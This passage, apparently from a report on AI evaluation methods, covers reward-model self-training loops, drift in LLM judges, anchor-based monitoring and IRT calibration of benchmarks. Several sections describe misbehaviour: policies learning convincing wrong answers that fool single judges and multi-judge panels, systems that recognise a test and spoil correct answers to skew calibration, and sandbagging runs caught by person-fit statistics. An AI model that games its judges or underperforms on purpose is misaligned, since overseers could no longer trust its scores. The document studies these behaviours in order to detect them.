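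Suppose the reward model predicts 1.0 for a prompt, then scores a correct answer at 0.4 and a wrong but confident one at 1.8. The update raises the wrong answer's score and lowers the correct one's, because no part of the procedure checks which answer is correct. SAVE can therefore sharpen a reward model's distinctions and adapt it to the policy's current style, but it can't directly correct a mistaken preference.

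Average accuracy across six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. Further training on an existing set of preference data gave 76.4%. The method is sensitive to small changes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned prediction with the actual average score of each group of answers, accuracy fell to about 69%. One likely reason is that some answers always score above the group's average and others below it, so the reward model learns to separate answers even when they are equally good.

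The benchmarks for SAVE and Mutual-Taught have labels from outside the loop, so they could reveal a reward model that was getting generally worse. But their answers are fixed and mostly unlike the current policy's, and they are least likely to include the policy's newest ways of exploiting the reward model. Both papers rely on AI judges to evaluate the policies' own answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would be stronger evidence. SAVE's starting model is also somewhat in doubt, because it belongs to the same Skywork series as the reward model that agreed suspiciously often with wrong benchmark labels.

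### Labels from how an answer came about

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on pairs of answers labelled by how they were produced, rather than by the judge's scores or the order in which they were produced. One model, the Challenger, invents difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In the other, an answer the models assemble from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

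These rules can be wrong, so Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. Its judgments matched the first kind of label 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% later on. For the second kind, agreement was 21.1% in the first round and didn't pass 50% until the fourth, so most of these labels were apparently backwards early in training. Agreement later reached 70% to 80%.

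The loop kept improving for ten rounds all the same. Some of the tests had checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, so a judge and a policy with the same blind spot couldn't have inflated the scores together:

| Tests | Before training | Ten rounds, frozen judge | Ten rounds, updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended answers | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

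With the frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, but training still achieved more than four fifths of the gain seen with the updated judge on checkable answers and about 60% of the gain on open-ended ones. Updating the judge therefore mattered more on the open-ended tests, where a shared error is hardest to rule out. The judge started as a reward model already trained on a large set of preferences, so the loop used no new outside labels but still depended on old ones. The models had at most 8 billion parameters.

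### More convincing wrong answers

A loop can also go wrong while its scores look excellent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share of correct answers had stayed at about 20%.

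When Zhou had the original judge grade the new wrong answers, its acceptance rate also rose, from 65% to 89%. The answers themselves had become more persuasive. They were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. As a control, Zhou trained the same model with rewards for matching the true answer. The judge's scores didn't inflate, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

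The room for inflation depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy, the judge's pass rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)\times P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}) \;-\; a\times P(\text{reject}\mid\text{correct})$$

which can't be more than $1-a$. A policy that is right 20% of the time can look up to 80 points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can gain only 10. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. Inflation isn't inevitable either. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

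Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Models from other families that had played no part in the self-play also accepted more of the wrong answers after it. Zhou then trained the policy with a reward that required approval from all three judges on a panel, each from a different family. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel was also fooled more often. The policy had apparently learned to exploit mistakes that the judges shared.

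The judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if in doubt, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. With this as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

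Accuracy stayed flat in that experiment too, so the better reward prevented inflation but did not improve the policy's mathematics. The method also needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that can be matched exactly, which rules out tasks such as writing a letter of condolence. On programming tasks, a weak judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution before grading, because most of its solutions were wrong.

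Zhou's results don't contradict J-Zero's, because the loops differ. J-Zero's judge was a separate model that had already learned from preference data, the judge's labels didn't come from its own verdicts, and J-Zero's policy was allowed to reason.

### Judges that are related to the policy

A company might try to avoid these problems by having another language model label the data, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that the choice of model matters. They fine-tuned copies of the same small model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or LLaMA 3.3, then had those three large models judge the copies against one another. Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours a model because that model learned from the judge, from a model derived from the judge, or from another model in the judge's family.

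Their leakage score compares two judges. Suppose each judge gives the copy that learned from it a 60% win rate, while the other judge gives that copy 40%. Each copy averages 50%, and its own judge's figure is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%. These are the average scores on two benchmarks:

| Pair of judges | Mistral copies | Qwen copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
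| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bottom row could mean that GPT-4o and LLaMA judge each other's copies fairly. It could also mean that they favor similar outputs, in which case both would overrate both copies and the score would still be close to zero. The score measures how far two judges disagree, so it can't detect a bias they share.

Leakage increased with the share of the training data that came from the related model. A company that trains its chatbot on another model's answers and then uses that model as a judge should therefore expect inflated scores, even if the judge has never seen the chatbot's outputs.

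### Choosing what to carry into the next round

The evidence for outside labels is the most consistent. In Zhou's control and Sarr's toy world, rewards or corrections based on the truth produced real gains where the closed loop had produced almost none. J-Zero's judge improved without new outside labels, but its clearest advantage was on open-ended tests.

There is good evidence for pooling old data only when its labels are sound. In J-Zero, the judge trained each round on new pairs alone. If it had pooled pairs from all rounds, the backwards labels from the first three would have stayed in its training data permanently.

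Wolf and colleagues provide good evidence for restarting the policy from a fixed checkpoint, though only for small models. Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, except for what the labels preserve. The only evidence for resetting the judge is the noisy results of Sarr's simulation. That simulation is also the only evidence for updating the judge slowly, so a company would have to test different update speeds on its own system, using labels from outside the loop.

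A few outside labels won't be enough to train a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A few hundred comparisons can still show whether a reward model's rankings have moved away from people's preferences, so a small labelling budget is better spent on checking the reward model than on training it.

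## Telling a changed judge from a changed system

If a chatbot's average score moves between January and June, either the chatbot or the judge may have changed. Exam boards have the same problem with essay markers, who can become harsher or more lenient from one year to the next. This looks like a change in the pupils to anyone who sees only the marks.

### Marking old papers again

The usual check is *trend scoring*, in which this year's raters mark some of an earlier year's papers again, as Donoghue and Sgammato describe in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025). The papers haven't changed, so a different average mark suggests a change in the raters. The scoring system for NAEP, the federal test that cast doubt on the gains in Kentucky and Texas, shows current scorers a pool of responses from an earlier assessment. NCES, which is responsible for NAEP, wants the two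 years' marks to agree nearly as often as two raters did in the earlier year. It allows the agreement rates to differ by 8 percent on two- and three-point items and by 10 percent on items with more points.

Failing to re-mark written answers can distort the linking of two test forms. In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, Liao et al. found a large error when the anchors included written answers that had not been re-marked. Leaving the written answers out reduced the bias for most test takers, but the error was still more than half a raw score point.

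The choice of which exam papers to rescore matters too. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) studied how the design of a rescoring exercise affects its statistics and showed that both the share of exact agreement and the usual t-statistic can mislead. Suppose 90% of exam papers deserve a pass and raters get one in ten wrong at random. Half of the papers that failed will then have deserved to pass. If equally strict raters rescore 50 passed and 50 failed papers, about 70 will pass, and the raters will seem to have become much more lenient. Sampling passed and failed papers in their original proportions would avoid this problem.

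The same warning applies to automated scoring, according to *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*. A company that picks old outputs by their January scores should therefore have January's judge score them again and use the second scores as the baseline.

Drift among trained human raters can be small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes the scoring contractor's own research, in which essay raters became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales of more than 400 points.

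### Severity as a term in the model

The *many-facet Rasch model* gives each rater a severity of its own. Apart from a term for repeated scorings, this is the form that Sunkavalli (2026) uses in *LLM Judges as Raters*:

$$\log \frac{P_{njdk}}{P_{njd(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that judge $j$ gives output $n$ a mark of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on criterion $d$. The output's quality is $\theta_n$, the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$, and the other two terms measure how hard the criterion is and how hard it is to reach mark $k$. If one judge is equally likely to give an output a 6 or a 7, a judge who is 1 logit more lenient will choose the 7 in 73% of the cases where they give one of those two marks.

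A score reflects only the difference between an output's quality and the judge's severity, just as a test result reflects the difference between ability and difficulty. The analyst can therefore separate quality from severity only if both judges have marked some of the same outputs. An exam board can afford to have examiners mark only a modest amount of the same work, but a company can have every AI judge mark every output.

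Sunkavalli did this with 12 AI judges from four providers, which marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The judges' correlations with the human marks, all between 0.47 and 0.56, did not reveal this spread, because adding a constant to all of a judge's marks, or subtracting one, does not change the correlation.

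On a set of English essays, the harshest and most lenient of eleven AI judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but after allowing for that, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the AI judges as between the people.

Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same provider, and severity changed in every pair:

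| Change of judge | Shift in the average ENEM mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' essay scores would have dropped by 133 points with no change in the essays. New versions raise or lower scores in no consistent pattern, even within the Sonnet line, so nobody could have predicted the correction.

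Trend scoring, marking the same essays with both versions, detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time with just 20 essays. The 19-point shift needed about 100. A new version changes some essays' marks more than others, and the standard deviation of the changes ranged from 47 to 104 points. With 20 essays, the average change therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points.

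Correcting for each judge's severity, by subtracting its average error on 100 human-marked essays, reduced the typical error on other essays only from 191 points to 160. The remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot remove.

A judge's severity also depends on its instructions. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation. Rewording the rubric barely changed how the judges ranked by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a judge stays consistent when its prompt is varied with typos, line breaks and synonyms, and only then compares it with people.

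One provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of the audit. A company that uses a provider's model as its judge may not be able to run January's version again in June, so it needs to save that version's scores on a fixed set of outputs while the version is still available.

### Two alarms

Marking a batch of old outputs again compares the judge on two dates. A company that scores answers continuously also wants to know soon after something changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combines two alarms for this purpose. The main one watches the live scores. A cheap judge scores every output, an expensive judge scores a sample, and the alarm sounds if quality seems to have fallen. The other alarm watches the expensive judge, in four steps:

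1. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of outputs, the anchors. The company keeps these out of the main monitor's calibration.
2. At regular intervals, such as once for every five live outputs, the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random.
3. The monitor computes the gap between the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It rescales the gap as $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, so that 0.5 means agreement. The baseline $q_0$ is the average gap when the original judge scores the whole set.
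4. The monitor bets that the gap has moved away from the baseline.

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each anchor multiplies it:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ can depend only on earlier anchors, and it is capped so that the wealth can't go below zero. This bettor makes money if the judge has become harsher, and a second bettor, with the sign reversed, makes money if the judge has become more lenient.

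While the judge stays the same, the gap equals $q_0$ on average and every bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a bettor's chance of ever reaching a wealth of $c$ is then at most $1/c$. Li's first dataset rates answers on five qualities, which makes ten bettors. If the alarm sounds when any of them reaches 100, each has at most a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, and the chance that any of the ten does is at most 10%. These limits hold for the whole run, however long it lasts and however often anyone checks.

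Suppose a new judge scores every anchor 0.1 lower. The rescaled gap falls by 0.05, so a bettor with a stake of 1 gains 5% per anchor. The bettor's wealth reaches 100 times its starting value after 95 anchors, or 475 live outputs if there is one anchor for every five. Larger stakes would get there sooner, while variation between anchors slows the growth.

A changed judge also distorts the live scores, so the main alarm may sound first. Li's rule therefore waits for a *guard window* of $W$ outputs before it blames the system:

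- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds.
- It is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds, unless the main alarm came more than $W$ outputs earlier.
- It is "system" if the main alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within $W$ outputs.

Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers and on human-rated summaries. Each run had 1,200 outputs, with any change coming after the first 300. One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Another kept the model but told it to mark more strictly. These are the results with 200 anchors, one for every five live outputs, and a guard window of 300 for the strict prompt:

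| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected as a changed judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Strict prompt attributed to the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms, Li's anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's default, compares recent gaps to the baseline after every new anchor, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

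The new version never led to a verdict of "system", but that is weak evidence for the rule because the main alarm sounds only when scores fall, and a more lenient judge raises them. The strict prompt is a better test because it also lowered the live scores. With that prompt, the rule gave a verdict of "system" in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers when the guard window was 50 outputs, and in 10 when it was 300.

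In half of those 120 runs, the system had also become worse. Li's rule returns "judge" in such cases by design, and 53 of the 110 correct attributions came from these runs. A verdict of "judge" therefore means the team should stop trusting the live scores until it has recalibrated, but the system may still have a fault. When only the system had changed, the method detected the change in 41 of 60 runs.

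Detection also depends on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, scored once every 20 outputs, Li's method detected the new version in only 4 of 60 runs. A company worried that a score has risen too easily would need a main alarm for increases, and a lenient judge could set it off just as the strict prompt set off Li's alarm.

### Origin, order and resolution

A company that has just retrained its own judge already knows that the judge has changed. It needs to know whether old and new scores can still share a scale. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, write a judge's score for an output $x$ as

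$$s(x) = g\big(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z}(x) + b\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}(x)$ is the judge's assessment of the output on several criteria, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights of those criteria, $b$ is an offset, and the function $g$ turns the total into a mark. A new version can change the offset (the *origin* of the scale), the weights (and with them the *order* of the outputs) or the steepness of $g$ (the scale's *resolution*). The marks in this example are invented:

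| Output | Old judge | New origin | New order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Adding 1 to the old marks corrects for the change of origin, but no similar conversion can correct for the change of order. Outputs A and B both had a 5, and the new judge gives them 7 and 5. Any rule for converting old marks has to turn every 5 into the same number, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. A has also overtaken C, and no rule that preserves the order of the old marks can reproduce that. The swap depends on differences between the outputs that the old marks don't record. To put January's outputs on June's scale, the company has to score them again with June's judge.

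In the last column the new judge can no longer tell the outputs apart, and the only remedy is not to use it.

Zhang and Yang looked for these failures in three pairs of open models. The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Of these, 48 served as anchors, including 12 chosen as clean and 12 as flawed. Shifts are in standard deviations, and a positive one means that the new version is stricter:

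| Change of judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Turnover in the top 30% | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37% | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39% | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 | 59% | Resolution |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals outside the anchor set the same mark. It still wrote a different justification for each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones, so the model was failing to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in marks, and the same model didn't collapse to a single mark when it graded code. A team that finds this failure should stop using that combination of model, prompt and task, but may be able to keep the model for something else.

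The 59% turnover overstates the effect of the new version, because 38% of the old Mistral version's top 30% changed when it scored the same proposals a second time. Beyond this kind of noise, the new versions added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. By that measure, the new Gemma version changed the old rankings most, although Gemma's average mark moved least.

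The new Gemma version was harsher on the weakest third of proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient on the strongest third, by 0.43. The best straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual marks had changed, so a stretched scale, which could also produce this pattern, explains little of that variation. The variation came out much the same when the judges scored the proposals again, so it was mostly real.

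A changed order can also be an improvement. The new Gemma version's marks had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the study's other judges. Even so, its marks can't go on the same chart as the old version's.

Zhang and Yang turn this into a test of about 200 judge calls on anchors, with three questions in a fixed order:

| Question | Sign of trouble | Remedy |
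|---|---|---|
| Does the new judge still discriminate? | Over half of its marks have one value, or its marks barely separate clean from flawed anchors | Withhold it |
| Have outputs changed places? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Score the outputs again, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of anchors change sides at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

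They set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested the first and last thresholds on two new pairs of commercial models. Both pairs passed the first check and triggered calibration. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, calibration reduced disagreements from 33% to 19% about which proposals passed.

The middle question is harder to apply. Taken literally, it would also have flagged the Qwen and GPT pairs, whose rankings changed by more than their own noise, though Zhang and Yang treated both mainly as changes of origin. Real version changes seem to mix the classes. If the company has kept the old outputs, rescoring them is safer because it is right for both kinds of change.

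### A judge that hasn't changed can still be wrong

Anchors detect a change in the judge because the graded system can't affect them. For the same reason, they don't include any behaviour the system has learned since people labelled the anchors.

Suppose a judge overrates padded answers by 1 point out of 10. In January 10% of the chatbot's answers were padded, and by June 60% are. On anchors from January, the judge's average error is 0.1 points in both months, so the anchor alarm doesn't sound. On live answers the average error grows from 0.1 to 0.6, which raises the average score by half a point with no gain in quality. A main alarm that detects increases would sound, and Li's rule would return "system". That verdict is correct, since the chatbot did change, but someone could easily take it to mean that the chatbot improved.

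In Zhou's self-play experiment, the original judge accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers after training, although the judge's weights hadn't changed. Anchors from before the training would not have revealed this increase.

A severity correction wouldn't help either, because it treats all outputs alike. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted many-facet Rasch models to human and AI ratings of 1,600 news summaries, then examined the errors that remained after accounting for severity. Expert raters' and larger AI judges' estimates of summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation for which cases produced large remaining errors was only 0.09. The AI judges had particular trouble assessing whether a summary was faithful to its source. If a policy learned to write fluent but unfaithful summaries, such judges would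 be grading the kind of output on which they are least dependable.

Anchors can also mismeasure the size of a real change. If the company fixes the padding fault, the judge's marks fall by 0.1 on the January anchors but by 0.6 on June's answers. An analyst who links the two scales through the anchors will correct for only a sixth of the change.

Zhang and Yang's results contain this kind of error in both directions. The new Gemma version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. Some of that difference may be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The GPT result is firmer because its intervals don't overlap. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. The same 48 anchors overstated one change and understated the other, so no single correction factor would have fixed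 both. All of these proposals came from the same kind of source, and none from a policy in training, whose outputs could move much further from the anchors.

The closest thing to a direct test gave a more reassuring result. Zhang and Yang had a model revise 40 proposals over six rounds, using a fixed judge's feedback. The proposals' scores rose, but they found no sign of gains specific to that judge, and the data ruled out any such gains of 0.26 standard deviations or more. However, six rounds of editing put far less pressure on a judge than training does, and the editing model was never trained on the scores. For a trained policy, the company needs labels on current outputs as well as on frozen ones.

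### Choosing anchors and keeping them separate

Anchors for a judge should cover the range of marks it gives. The old Gemma version gave its first 24 anchors only marks from 6 to 8. A straight line fitted to those marks was far too steep, and it turned a gap of 0.06 standard deviations on other proposals into one of 0.74. Zhang and Yang also found that picking 8 anchors at random often left no clean ones or no flawed ones. About 24 were enough for a working judge if they included both kinds.

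*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of anchor: a single model whose answers a judge compares with those of every other model. Of the 22 models tested as anchors, middling ones gave rankings closest to those from comparing every pair, while the strongest and weakest did worst. The strongest, o3, beat all its rivals on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the rivals. A company that measures each new chatbot by its win rate against January's answers will have the same problem once the chatbot wins nearly every comparison, because further progress will hardly change the win rate.

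A company short of labels will be tempted to train its next judge on the anchors, because they are carefully labelled. A judge that has learned those 200 labels can reproduce them without judging anything else better. Its gap on the anchors shrinks towards zero and may stay there while its errors on live outputs grow, so the company can no longer use the gap to detect the next change. Using anchors to choose or write the judge's prompt is milder but does similar damage. If a team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the anchors, part of that agreement is luck. If it includes anchors in the prompt as labelled examples, the judge can copy their labels.

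The simplest protection is to divide the labelled outputs at the start, using one part to calibrate the judge and the other only to monitor it. The calibration part can be fairly small if the judge's main fault is its severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, a constant correction left a typical error of 162 points when estimated from 30 essays and 160 when estimated from 100. Estimating a slope as well takes more data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that straight-line rescaling was unreliable with fewer than about 40 labelled items. With 200 labels, a company could use 50 for calibration and 150 for monitoring, though according to Li's results, the smaller monitoring set would make it slower to notice a small change in the judge, or more likely to miss it.

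## Calibrating on systems that recognise the test or answer strategically

A company can keep a judge's anchors out of its chatbot's reach, but it can't calibrate a benchmark without answers from AI systems. The methods for estimating item difficulty come from human testing, where hundreds or thousands of people take a test separately and most try their best. There are fewer AI systems, and many are near-copies of one another. Some may also answer differently when they recognise a test.

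### Many models, few ancestors

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) calibrated the 14,042 questions of MMLU on 1,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Only 869 of them were distinct, and they came from just 50 combinations of model family and size. Related models tend to share training data and therefore mistakes, so twenty versions of Llama reveal less about a question than twenty unrelated models would. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

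$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ models come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the models in a group answer an item after accounting for ability. If the 1,000 models formed 50 equal groups and $\rho$ were 0.5, they would give about as much information as 95 independent models. The standard error of an item's difficulty would then be at least 0.2 logits, instead of 0.06.

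The MMLU audit treats this duplication as harmless for item difficulties. When it calibrated two random halves of the models separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.99. But both halves contained the same model families, so the agreement shows only that the estimates are precise for this mixture of families. Putting every Llama model in one half and every Qwen model in the other would be a harder test.

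*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports similar stability with only 12 models. Leaving out one model at a time gave difficulties that correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more on average. This suggests that no single model had much influence on the difficulties, though each new set was estimated from 11 of the same 12 models as the original.

The models on a leaderboard are not a random sample. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. The contributor's identity explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. That 9% also includes differences in training and documentation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what to submit.

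Calibration is also subject to the winner's curse when a developer submits only the best of many variants. If 27 equally able variants each have a 50% chance on each of 100 questions, the best will get about 60 right by chance. An analyst who knew the variants' ability from other tests would then estimate that the questions are about 0.4 logits easier than they are.

### Gaps in the range of ability

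Calibration software usually assumes that abilities are normally distributed, but AI systems can form clusters, such as small open models and frontier models. Suppose a sample has 20 systems of ability −2 and 20 of ability 2, and an item has a discrimination of 2. If the item's difficulty is 0, an average of 0.4 weak systems and 19.6 strong ones will pass. If its difficulty is 0.5, the averages are 0.1 and 19.1. The sample can barely distinguish the two difficulties, but a new system of ability 0 would have a 50% chance of passing if the difficulty is 0 and a 27% chance if it is 0.5.

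In a small sample, an item can also split the systems perfectly by chance, with every strong one passing and every weak one failing. The best-fitting discrimination is then infinite. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated eight safety benchmarks, with more than 5,000 items in total, on up to 192 language models. One benchmark, HarmBench, consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. When they split the models in half and picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items from one half, those items kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other, which suggests that they had been selected partly by luck. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised this to 76%.

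Human data give some idea of how much it matters to assume a normal latent distribution. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (Lee, 2026) fitted 504 data sets twice, once with a normal distribution and once with a flexible one. Reliability usually changed little when the item estimates were held fixed, but in some data sets it changed more when the whole model was refitted. Item estimates and personal scores didn't change in parallel, so checking one isn't enough to validate the other.

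### Estimation tools under AI conditions

The broadest test of these methods on AI-like data is a simulation by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated answers under three IRT models, and checked whether four estimation tools could recover the truth:

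- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that make the recorded answers most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of parameters, with the more plausible sets turning up more often.
- Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the plausible parameters, which is faster but approximate.
- The neural pseudo-Siamese estimator, from *Lost in Benchmarks?*, uses linked neural networks to estimate the parameters of an IRT formula.

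Across 18,000 conditions, classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable estimators could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Both kinds of estimator are therefore a problem for a benchmark with thousands of items and a few dozen models.

Real data show the first difficulty clearly. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran mirt, a standard package for marginal maximum likelihood, on the answers of 2,211 models. It worked on benchmarks of 541 and 756 items but failed to converge on four with between 1,192 and 12,032 items. In their simulations, a package based on variational inference was so much less accurate that they left it out of the real-data comparison. (They were proposing a faster method of their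 own.)

Error estimates can at least show which items to distrust. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds them to the neural estimator, which originally reported only single best values. These error estimates matter most for items on which few models gave contrasting answers.

The number of models needed also depends on what they are used for. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR revised its tasks between two versions of the measure, and Costa had results on both for only seven models. Costa's fit implies that an 8-fold difference between two models' horizons on the old version becomes about 12-fold on the new one, with an uncertainty range of 8-fold to 18-fold. Costa projects that detecting a 10% stretch of the scale would take about 31 shared models, assuming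 the same noise and spread of results.

### Holding back during calibration

More models won't help if some of them fail items on purpose. Suppose an analyst knows the abilities of some systems from ordinary questions and wants to calibrate an item about dangerous chemistry. Its true difficulty is 0 and its discrimination is 1. The sample has equal numbers of systems at four levels of ability, and the stronger ones more often recognise the test and spoil a correct answer:

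| Ability | Would pass if trying | Correct answers spoiled | Recorded pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | None | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | None | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | A quarter | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | Half | 44% |

The two-parameter curve that best fits the last column has a difficulty of about 1.6 and a discrimination of about 0.2. On a test of such items, a later system of ability 0 that tries its best will receive an ability estimate of 1.6, which makes it look much more dangerous than it is. A later system of ability 2 that spoils half of its correct answers will receive an estimate of about 0.5.

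The low discrimination may do more lasting damage. An adaptive test would almost never choose this item, and a team cleaning up the benchmark might delete it as probably mislabelled. The benchmark would then lose the items on which strong systems deliberately underperform.

Strategic answers can also distort a link, but in the opposite direction from a leak. If June's systems held back enough to make all five anchors in the linking example look 0.6 logits harder, the link would show a gain of 0.2 logits instead of 0.8.

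On a safety benchmark, the distortion is usually in the opposite direction. Refusing a harmful request counts as correct, so a system that behaves more safely when it recognises the test passes more often than it would in ordinary use, and recalibration makes the items look easier than they are.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Educational testers look for cheating and careless answering with *person-fit statistics*, which measure how well one test taker's answers match the pattern that the fitted model predicts. A common one starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

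$$\ell = \sum_j \big[x_j \log P_j + (1-x_j)\log(1-P_j)\big], \qquad l_z = \frac{\ell - \mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)}}$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if the system passed item $j$ and 0 if it failed, and $P_j$ is the system's chance of passing that item, given its estimated ability. The expected value and variance are those for a system that follows the model. A strongly negative $l_z$ means the answers are improbable.

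Suppose two systems answer four Rasch items with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. One passes only the two easy items, and the other passes only the two hard ones. Both receive an ability estimate of 0 because they get the same number right, but the person-fit statistic $l_z$ is 0.9 for the first system and −4.5 for the second.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench requests. They told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They call this sandbagging, the usual word for deliberate underperformance, although the caution raised the models' scores. A run counted as suspicious if its $l_z$ fell below a cut-off that 10% of 171 ordinary models also fell below:

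| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 runs (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 runs (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 runs (35%) |

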